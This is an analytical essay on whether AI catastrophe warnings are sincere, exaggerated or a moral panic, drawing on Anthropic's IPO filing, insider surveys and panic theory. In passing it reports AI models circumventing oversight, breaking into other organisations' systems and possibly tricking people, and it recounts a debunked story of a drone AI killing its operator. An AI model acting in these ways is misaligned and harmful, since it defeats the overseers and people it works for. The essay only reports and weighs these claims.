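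Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He seems right about the sales motive, at least in its simple form. A customer who believes that a product may evade human control has a reason to buy a different one, and a government with the same belief may restrict the product. The distraction motive fits the evidence only partly. Amodei's essay covered misuse and economic disruption as well as loss of control, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons kept both subjects in the news.

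The third motive is regulatory capture. James Lewis, who called the existential threat from AI nonsense, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether this is true depends on the rule. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Exempting small developers would remove most of the larger company's advantage.

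A limit on how fast companies may improve their models could also favour the leaders, because if every company improves at the same rate, the leader stays in front. A fixed cap on capability would let the others catch up. Amodei has proposed limits on the rate of progress, and Anthropic is at or near the front, so critics are right to examine the details. But either rule would also cost Anthropic revenue it could have earned from better models.

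### Anthropic's share offering

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on October 26 and went public on November 19. This timing is the best circumstantial evidence for the sales motive, because the company needed investors while it was telling the public how powerful AI had become.

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models were getting better at circumventing oversight, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

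The length of a company's risk section alone is a poor sign of how alarmed the company is. The prospectus of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words on risks. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's filing is therefore weak evidence of what its executives privately believe.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning from the company's IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. This tells investors about a possible liability without making the product sound any better. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus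 about those. That second prospectus could also show whether Anthropic describes the danger differently to people who aren't buying its shares.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the offering was worth about $81 billion and the company ended its first day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. The warnings did not frighten investors away. But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them, so the price isn't evidence that the warnings helped.

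The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI first. It also says Anthropic quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

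The signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include Soares and Yampolskiy, who expect superintelligence to be fatal, and Pinker, who does not. Another is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and is a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Some also have commercial interests in AI. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

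The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is often useful to people who think AI warnings are marketing, but it supports them less than it may seem to. It objects that Anthropic's conduct is reckless given the danger, and someone who makes that objection thinks the danger is real. A warning can be true even if the company that gives it profits from it or fails to act on it.

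### The race with China

People who want AI to move faster make threat claims too. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and the United States and the West do not. ABC News reports that President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. His adviser David Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

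The race argument benefits several groups that otherwise want different things, like the German coalition that Snyder described. Investors can use it to argue against regulation, contractors to win military orders, and data centre developers to get permits. Anthropic uses it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. If haste led to an accident, the public would suffer most of the harm. By Friedman's reasoning, exaggeration is most likely when a few groups benefit and the public bears the harm in this way.

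In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the actual nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limits on the risk from nuclear power, with an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

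The comparison shows that a government can compete with a rival and still set safety limits. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that AI works well enough to give a military much advantage, but AI agents have become far more capable since they wrote. They also treat "AI safety" proponents as people who want to speed up military adoption. That may be true of a company that wants democracies to stay ahead, but hardly of people campaigning for a pause.

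Kaufmann's markers also apply to warnings about losing the AI race to China. It is a double standard to dismiss extinction as speculation but accept, without any estimate, that losing to China would be catastrophic. Trump's "hoax" claim comes close to circular logic, because it turns any argument for caution into further evidence of a Chinese threat. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" can't be tested until someone defines winning.

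China may still be a serious rival. Chinese companies build capable models, and an authoritarian government could use AI for surveillance or war. But Americans also believed in a missile gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Anyone who says that China is about to overtake the United States should be able to say in what, by when, and how a six-month pause would change the result.

### How much a motive should count

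A speaker's motive affects how much we learn from their warning. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. The table gives invented figures for how often four kinds of speaker would warn about it.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance that it is real after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 10% | 47% |
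| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Would warn whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Loses from warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

A strong enough motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it never lowers the chance that the danger is real below the original 10%. The fact that a speaker profits from a warning therefore doesn't show that the danger is false. The same applies to reassurance, so LeCun's company and Andreessen's investments don't show that either man is wrong.

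AI companies gain from some warnings and lose from others. A company risks little by saying vaguely that AI is becoming enormously powerful. When Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, it risked being sued and losing customers, so its report deserves more weight.

Friedman cautions that incentives "push, pull, and create general tendencies" and that people often resist them. Ng lists many reasons for exaggeration but says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about a policy's effects. Setting motives aside is easy when the evidence is public, because readers can look for flaws in a published argument without knowing who paid for it. Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word, as when a chief executive describes a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

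## Telling sincere error from deliberate exaggeration

A listener who has to take someone's word about a danger will want to know whether the speaker believes it. Rosenberg (2025), a former White House and State Department official, distinguishes two ways of appealing to fear in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper reserves the term "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calls a sincere appeal to fear "threat emphasis."

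In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Friedman counts any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger as threat inflation. That would include sincere overstatements of risk, which Rosenberg would exclude.

### Scaring the American people

In early 1947, President Truman wanted money to help Greece and Türkiye resist communism, but the public was weary of war. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Dean Acheson, who became Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that selling the policy sometimes took language "clearer than truth".

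More than fifty years later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was frustrated by public opinion on the Iraq War and told his staff to "keep elevating the threat". When retired generals campaigned for his resignation, he wrote that Americans should "realize they are surrounded in the world by violent extremists".

Of the three, only Acheson admitted that what officials said differed from what they knew. Vandenberg recommended frightening people, which a sincere person might also do. Rumsfeld may have believed what he said about extremists, but the timing of his warnings counts against him, because the generals' complaints about him were not evidence about terrorists. Rosenberg concedes that inflation and emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions.

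She thinks officials should avoid deliberate inflation at all costs, but she warns that sincere emphasis can also have dangerous effects, because speakers can't control how other people use the fear. After Truman described communism as a global threat, Republicans asked why he wasn't doing more for the Kuomintang, the nationalists fighting China's communists. In 1948 he approved money for the Kuomintang to protect his plans for rebuilding Europe, although he had warned that this would be "pouring money down a rat hole". President Bush told Americans that "Islam is peace", yet hate crimes against Muslims rose by 500% between 2000 and 2009.

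Sincere warnings can also fail to prompt action. Most people who warn about climate change believe what they say, but decades of warnings have not produced laws to match. Rosenberg suggests that a problem this large can make people apathetic.

She doesn't discuss AI, but AI warnings could go wrong in similar ways. Politicians persuaded by an advocate that AI will be immensely powerful may demand that the United States build it before China does. A company leader who has called for a slowdown may find it awkward to say later that the danger has shrunk. And people who hear that AI could kill everyone by 2030 may give up.

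### Believing what it suits you to believe

Many speakers fall somewhere between deliberate exaggeration and a fair weighing of the evidence. Jervis and other scholars of political psychology use the term "motivated bias" for errors that come from a person's needs or wishes, which people can make without lying. For example, a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment has a motive to believe it is the world's most important problem, and an executive with a model to launch has a motive to believe the model is safe.

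Some harsh critics of the AI industry accept that it includes sincere believers. Doctorow's *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026) argues that AI insiders have terrified themselves. He thinks this explains how a company can hire a sales team while panicking that its product has a 10% chance of ending humanity. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) dismisses the warnings as hype but accepts that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) emphasizes money more, and describes extinction warnings as a way for insiders to claim that their work deserves unprecedented investment.

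Friedman would be wary of attributing exaggeration to sincere error, because he thinks scholars blame misperception too often. He gives three reasons why they do. It flatters them by making them the experts who can correct leaders' mistakes. It leads to technical remedies, such as better intelligence, that threaten nobody important. It also spares them from studying dishonesty, which politicians hide. He thinks nations misjudge threats mainly because they are deliberately misled, although he accepts that some new leaders believe the exaggerations they repeat because they grew up hearing them.

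His point applies to AI. Better testing of models is easy to recommend because even the companies say they want it, but it would do little about an executive who knowingly overstated the results. Critics of the companies have the opposite temptation, which is to call a speaker a liar so that they don't have to address the speaker's argument.

### What people believe in private

One way to catch deliberate exaggeration is to compare what people tell the public with what they tell each other. They are probably inflating the threat if they are calmer in private, and playing it down if they are more alarmed.

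In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The figures below for working time and economic growth come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey.

| | US adults (10,980) | Anthropic staff (1,334) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
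| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work (workers only) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Say that AI cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less (users at work only) | 26% | 59% |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030, when Anthropic's economic model uses their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

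The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers think the staff expect more from AI because they have had a different experience of it. Selection and motivated bias could also explain some of the gap, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join Anthropic, and employees may own shares that will be worth more if their predictions come true.

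These answers are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere when they predict rapid progress, or at least that their own staff don't find these predictions absurd. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the main findings concern capabilities and jobs. An employee could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think AI is very unlikely to kill anyone. The staff were also answering their employer, which is less private than talking to a friend.

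*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24, addresses the question of danger more directly. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the two companies, where many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

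Company leaders have also warned about these risks in public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Hubinger wrote in September, quoting Amodei's essay, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Amodei repeated the point when Anthropic went public, even though a company might prefer to sound reassuring at such a time. Several employees complained that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. If the executives were exaggerating for effect, their staff would more likely be embarrassed by the warnings than find them too weak.

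This evidence is limited. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and frightened employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Employees' fears also don't show what the executives believe.

Old emails are better evidence on that point. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is consistent with the blog post about superhuman AI he had published three months earlier, so he does not appear to have invented the worry later. The email also shows he was already thinking about beating a competitor.

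Anthropic publicly calls for regulation, but its leaked draft of a federal AI law would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the proposed Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it would be better than passing nothing. A company that fears catastrophe might still prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but Anthropic's warnings alone would probably have led people to expect a tougher bill.

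In the previous example, Anthropic asked for less in private than its public warnings implied. Its internal risk report differs because the private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research sounded more alarming than the public wording. Neither case fits the simple accusation that Anthropic talks up a danger it doesn't believe in.

### What speakers give up

A sacrifice is good evidence of belief because a sincere person loses less by making it than someone who is exaggerating. For example, someone who expects AI to end the world within a few years has little use for shares that might pay off in ten.

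Suppose that half of the AI company employees who warn about catastrophe really believe in it. Suppose also that 5% of the believers would resign and give up shares over it, but only 0.5% of the others would. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence works:

believers among those who resign = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 91%

believers among those who stay = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 49%

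A costly resignation, such as Coxon's or Kokotajlo's, is therefore strong evidence that the person who resigned was sincere. Most of their colleagues stayed, but that is almost no evidence that those colleagues are insincere, since they may need the money or think they can do more good from inside.

A whole company's sacrifices are harder to assess. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but some of its old allies think it has sacrificed too little. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the safety movement that helped create it.

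In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) tries to infer Anthropic's beliefs from its conduct. CA23 concludes that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it would then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. After that, in CA23's account, Anthropic would complete an "intelligence explosion" and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead may be less than a month.

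A critic could see the same race as proof that Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings. According to CA23, the company believes them and is taking an enormous gamble. Its conduct so far fits both explanations. CA23 accepts, for instance, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, so even a company that believed its warnings would have a reason to sell as much as it could.

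### Who removed the caveats

Caveats can disappear at any stage between a researcher's notes and a newspaper's front page. Their removal is evidence of deliberate exaggeration if the speaker did it, as the Bush administration did with the dissents on Iraq, but an editor's cuts don't show whether the speaker was sincere.

Axios ran Mills's report under a headline about models "too powerful to ever release", even though some insiders thought the problem fixable. A few hours later, Raw Story retold the report in *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). The article's opening lines were much closer to Mills's report than its headline was. The employees weren't responsible for either headline, and a reader who saw only the second would have a poor idea of what they think.

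### The French refrigerator hack

A writer can also mislead people while keeping the caveats in. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) illustrates this with a post that Gary Marcus had published a day earlier, on October 22. Marcus listed recent incidents to argue that his prediction of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity" had come true and that regulation should cover more than the most advanced models. Lawson, who has studied how Americans argue about cybersecurity, found four tactics in the post that he had seen in earlier warnings of digital doom.

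He calls the first "conflation", which means treating several different threats as one. Marcus listed AI agents that were getting into bank accounts alongside cyberattacks in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and deepfakes. Together they look like one huge threat, but no single policy could deal with all of them. Rosenberg advises politicians to describe a threat as accurately and narrowly as possible.

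Strategic ambiguity is wording vague enough to let readers fill in the frightening part themselves. Hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets on October 11, and Marcus wrote that the attacks "may have been facilitated by agents".

The same sentence is also Lawson's main example of appropriation, using the alarm from one kind of event to raise fear of another. The refrigerator attack was real, but there was little sign that AI agents had taken part. When Politico looked into that question, its experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. The Wikipedia article on the attack that Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents.

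Lawson also found appropriation in an Associated Press story. The reporter wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI was involved, then quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor, who said an AI company's experiment might have caused the attack. OpenAI had breached an Australian health department's website the month before, so the idea was not absurd, but there was no evidence for it.

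Chandrasekaran added that people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI. Lawson calls this determinism, which means presenting one possible future as certain, and notes that critics of AI often do it too.

Lawson is right about the refrigerators, but "tactics" implies an intention that he does not prove. An honest writer who was unsure would also say "may have been." It is more useful to check the evidence behind the hedge, and in this case there was no evidence that AI agents were involved and some that they were not. Lawson is also rather hard on the forecasts. Attackers using AI became much more active that autumn, so Marcus and Chandrasekaran were broadly right about the trend, even though the refrigerator attack was a bad example of it.

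### Who corrects their mistakes

Someone who cares about accuracy should correct an error even when the error helps their cause. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator, whose orders had been stopping it from killing the enemy. The story spread widely, but Doctorow (2023) explains in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* that no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

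Doctorow calls the story a lie and says that it spread because it has "a business-model". Hamilton presented a thought experiment as a test, but he admitted this within days of the news reports, which fits serious carelessness better than a plan to deceive. Doctorow also notes that the retraction got less attention than the story, so a correction can be a sign of the speaker's honesty and still leave most of the audience misinformed.

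The timing of a correction also matters. Six months after the invasion, President Bush acknowledged that there was no evidence linking Hussein to September 11, but by then the admission could no longer affect the decision. Anthropic did somewhat better when it retreated from its letter to Congress about the intrusions by its models, but that letter had reassured people too much. Withdrawing a warning would be a harder test for the company. If no swarm of AI agents has come close to building the botnet Amodei described by the end of his forecast period in September 2027, readers can see whether he says so.

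### Why a sincere warning can still be wrong

The Bush administration misled people about Iraq, but it was often open about how it reasoned. *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (Robin, 2013) gives two examples. When the journalist Diane Sawyer asked Bush about the difference between saying that Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and saying that he could move to acquire them, Bush replied, "So what's the difference?" Richard Perle, a prominent supporter of the war, guessed that Iraq's nuclear programme was further along than people thought. "It's always further than we think," he said, because analysts limit themselves to what they can prove.

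Perle was candid about a bad method. If the truth is always worse than the evidence, no evidence can be reassuring. Robin traces this attitude to Cardinal Richelieu, who held that affairs of state, unlike ordinary justice, could not always wait for proof. The worse the imagined disaster, the less proof leaders demand, and the sceptic then has to show that it won't happen. An AI researcher who frankly says that nobody can rule out extinction may put sceptics in the same position without meaning to.

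Passing all four tests shows only that someone believes what they say. Team B's members probably believed in the Soviet ambitions they described, but their forecasts were still poor. In the AI debate, Bender and colleagues accept that the people they criticise are sincere but think them badly mistaken. To show that someone is mistaken, critics have to answer their arguments rather than question their honesty.

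A danger can be real even when someone deliberately exaggerates it. A reader who catches a person doing this should stop relying on that person's word and judge the danger by evidence that other people can check.

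## Telling threat inflation from moral panic and technology panic

Fear of a danger can grow out of proportion even if no elite sets out to exaggerate it. Newspapers copy one another's stories, parents worry about things they didn't grow up with, and politicians want to be seen to act. Sociologists and psychologists have theories of how this happens, and people who dismiss AI warnings often borrow their terms. It matters which theory is right, because the remedies differ. The public needs well-informed people to contradict company leaders who inflate a threat, but fear of an unfamiliar machine may fade as people get used to it.

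### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. At Easter 1964, groups of young people scuffled in the English seaside town of Clacton, broke some windows and wrecked some beach huts. One newspaper ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Editors, politicians and other respectable people came to see two youth fashions, the Mods and the Rockers, as a threat to society's values. Cohen called a group seen this way a "folk devil".

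In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria, which Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the conduct or the threat it poses.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and can fade just as fast.

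Garland thinks this list leaves out the moral part. In a moral panic, people fear for a whole way of life and treat the offence as a symptom of something larger. For example, after gunmen killed five people in London in early 2007, the opposition politician Alan Duncan announced "a collapse of authority" and complained in the same statement about asthma, binge drinking and a shortage of organ donors.

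Goode and Ben-Yehuda also described three ways a moral panic can start, which the reference publisher EBSCO lists as grassroots, elite-engineered and interest-group. In a grassroots panic, the public is already anxious, and the press and politicians only express that anxiety. In an elite-engineered panic, powerful people stir up fear on purpose, often to distract from something else. In an interest-group panic, organizations such as campaign groups, professional associations or the police stir up the fear, though they may believe their own warnings. The elite-engineered model is nearly the same as threat inflation, so a single episode can be both a moral panic and a case of threat inflation.

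### Technology panic

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, a 2020 paper by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a repeating pattern. A new technology spreads, and people worry about its effects on the young. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology, and they work too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives, and attention shifts to that. Orben's examples range from novels to smartphones, and include a 1941 study that found more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

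Experts help keep this cycle going. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychology could become "an accomplice" to it. She proposes better research that applies lessons from one technology to the next.

Familiarity also seems to reduce fear. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. It notes that Socrates expected writing to ruin students' memories. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some worries about AI will fade, as worries about portable cameras did. But a fear that fades wasn't necessarily groundless, since people may have fixed the problem or got used to it.

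### How Thierer joined the two ideas

Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) connected these theories to the study of foreign policy. Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, as Brito and Watkins did, and cited their paper on cyberwar. He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, and treated it as a kind of moral panic. Using Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation, he called threat inflation the rhetorical device "most crucial to all technopanics". He argued that inflated claims frighten people, who then demand controls on the technology.

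His best example is the alarm about online pornography in 1995. A study by Martin Rimm of Carnegie Mellon University reported that 83.5% of online images were pornographic, and *Time* put the story on its cover. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but members of Congress had already quoted its figures, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material online. In another example, from 2011, a blogger and then the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had disabled a water pump in Illinois. Investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason.

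Thierer's evidence about MySpace is weaker. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted to ban social networks in schools and libraries because of fears about sexual predators. Thierer replied that only 115 of about 150,200 child abductions fitted the stereotype of a stranger snatching a child. But that figure comes from a study published in 2002, before MySpace existed, and it counts kidnappings. An adult can groom and abuse a child online without kidnapping them.

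He also chose alarms that had turned out to be false, so his cases can't show how often alarms about technology are false. And he calls fear appeals logical fallacies, but a fear appeal can be sound, as in "Smoking causes cancer, so don't smoke."

Joining the two theories also blurs a useful distinction between inflating a threat and believing an inflated one. Thrall and Cramer's definition requires an effort by elites, so Rimm may have inflated a threat, but a parent who believed what they read in *Time* did not. Contradicting Rimm's claims would have helped in both cases, but the parent could not have learned what was actually online from an account of his motives.

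### Securitization

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, is about what a warning allows people to do. A speaker with some authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. If the audience accepts this, the government gains powers it could not otherwise have justified. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, so a successful securitization is not necessarily an exaggeration.

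In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply securitization theory to 25 American texts about AI. They distinguish the language of threats, which names an adversary and justifies emergency action, from the language of risks, which supports continuing precautions through ordinary regulation. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, uses the language of threats. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly uses the language of risks.

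They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based because it presents AI as a danger to humanity's survival and compares it with nuclear war. That seems too strong. The statement doesn't name an adversary or call for emergency powers. It also compares AI with pandemics, which governments prepare for largely through ordinary health agencies. A better example of emergency thinking about AI came in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence sooner.

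The theory's remedy is to return the subject to normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines already face testing and reporting rules, and that nobody had to declare an emergency to impose them. By this standard, Amodei's call for audits and outside evaluators is fairly ordinary, while Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is much less so.

| Theory | Who starts the alarm | Who or what gets the blame | How long it lasts | What would count against the diagnosis |
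|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inflation | Elites, in or out of government | Usually an enemy, sometimes a technology | Until someone with evidence contradicts it and the public listens | A disinterested analysis supports the claim |
| Moral panic | The public, interest groups or elites | A group of people cast as immoral | Often weeks or months, though new laws may remain | The harm is as great as people feared, or nobody is cast as a folk devil |
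| Technology panic | Parents, politicians, researchers and the press | A new technology, often for its effect on the young | Until people get used to it or a newer one replaces it | Concern stays high among people who know the technology well |
| Securitization | Anyone with the authority to speak about security | A threat to the survival of a state or of humanity | Until the subject returns to normal politics | The speaker wants only ordinary rules |

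### The 2024 paper on an AI technopanic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024) with Thierer and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics discuss it calmly. They list four signs of a panicky article: religious language about godlike machines or the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of what those controls would cost.

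People who call the AI warnings a panic can easily find examples. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" to make people act. An editor at the Guardian reported that a feature on the worst that AI could do had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best, which gives newspapers a reason to print more stories about the worst.

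Two researchers interviewed early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Counting the signatures as support for the extinction argument therefore overstates how many signatories accepted it.

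The rest of the case is less convincing. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues picked "notable" examples, which can't show how common such writing is. Some of the examples aren't panicky, such as a remark by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that a superintelligence might cause extinction because it was competent and had the wrong goals. The remark states the misalignment argument plainly, and its tone doesn't show whether the argument is true. The four signs don't show whether a warning is true either, because an accurate warning about a deadly new virus might well call for sweeping controls.

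They also cite New York's panic about electricity as a fear that experience dispelled. But in the 1880s high-voltage wires were killing people in the city's streets, and the authorities had many of them cut down and moved underground. New Yorkers came to trust electricity partly because it had become safer.

The paper deserves credit for predicting that talk of doom would become less dominant, because panics die down as people get to know a technology. In September 2026, such talk was more prominent than ever. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues could reply that this is a new wave, but then they would need to explain how long worry can last before it no longer counts as a panic.

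### Applying the five criteria to AI

AI meets the criterion of concern. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly.

There is hostility too, but it has many targets. Luccioni and LaCroix's *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, activists throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre site in Amsterdam, and vandals attacking Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Unlike Cohen's folk devils, who were teenagers with little power to answer back, AI companies are among the richest in the world and have lobbyists.

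Writers suspected of using AI are much closer to Cohen's Mods and Rockers, because they are a fairly powerless group facing moral outrage on poor evidence. Luccioni and LaCroix report that amateur detectives search books for signs of AI writing and that authors have lost contracts, prizes and jobs over such suspicions. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and early research found that detection software was biased against non-native speakers. Moral panic theory may therefore explain a good deal about the reaction to AI but little about warnings of extinction.

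Consensus about AI is stronger among the public than among its leaders. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, but the president called talk of its dangers to humanity a hoax. In a classic moral panic, as Stuart Hall and his co-authors described it in 1978, officials, experts and editors all speak "with one voice". Garland thinks such unity has become rare and that many alarms now turn into culture wars, in which each side has its own experts and newspapers.

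How volatile concern about AI looks depends on what one measures. News coverage jumped in September 2026, and Luccioni and LaCroix collect headlines such as "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade", though these may not be typical. Public opinion has moved more slowly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in August 2023. It was still 50% in June 2025, by which time a panic should have faded. The Monmouth figure for 2015 also shows that nearly half the public was worried years before ChatGPT.

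Expert concern has lasted even longer, since Amodei and others were already discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013. Many of the people raising the alarm also build the technology, and many AI company employees are among the most frightened people in the debate, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their fear. They could still be wrong, since colleagues can share a mistake for a decade, but their familiarity with AI counts against calling any such mistake a technology panic.

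Another reason for the poor fit, according to Garland, is that moral panics are about threats to a moral code, whereas fears of nuclear accidents or global warming are about material hazards. A warning that AI agents could take over the internet is about a material hazard. Worries that AI is making students dishonest or replacing human art are closer to a moral panic.

### A panic that companies start themselves

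Luccioni and LaCroix recognize that AI fits Cohen's model badly, so they propose an "inverted" moral panic. Respectable people condemned outsiders in Cohen's cases, whereas here, they argue, the leaders of AI companies warn about their own product to make it sound powerful. In their account, the folk devil is an imaginary machine with a will of its own. They add that the public's anger helps the companies, because protesters who attack "AI" as a single menace accept the companies' picture of it.

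People have tried to stir up alarm about their own industry before. Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a moral panic about ecstasy at acid house raves because they wanted the publicity. The producers needed other people to do the condemning, whereas AI executives do some of it themselves.

They rightly point out that "AI" can mean a small program that looks for tumours, a chatbot, or a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that evidence about one is often useless for judging another. They note that some protest posters show killer robots and others show how much water chatbots use. But if "AI" has no single meaning, there can't be a single panic about it. The paper also calls some of the anxieties "genuine and justified" and treats opposition to data centres as a reaction to real strain on power and water supplies, so by its own account much of the hostility to AI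 is not a panic.

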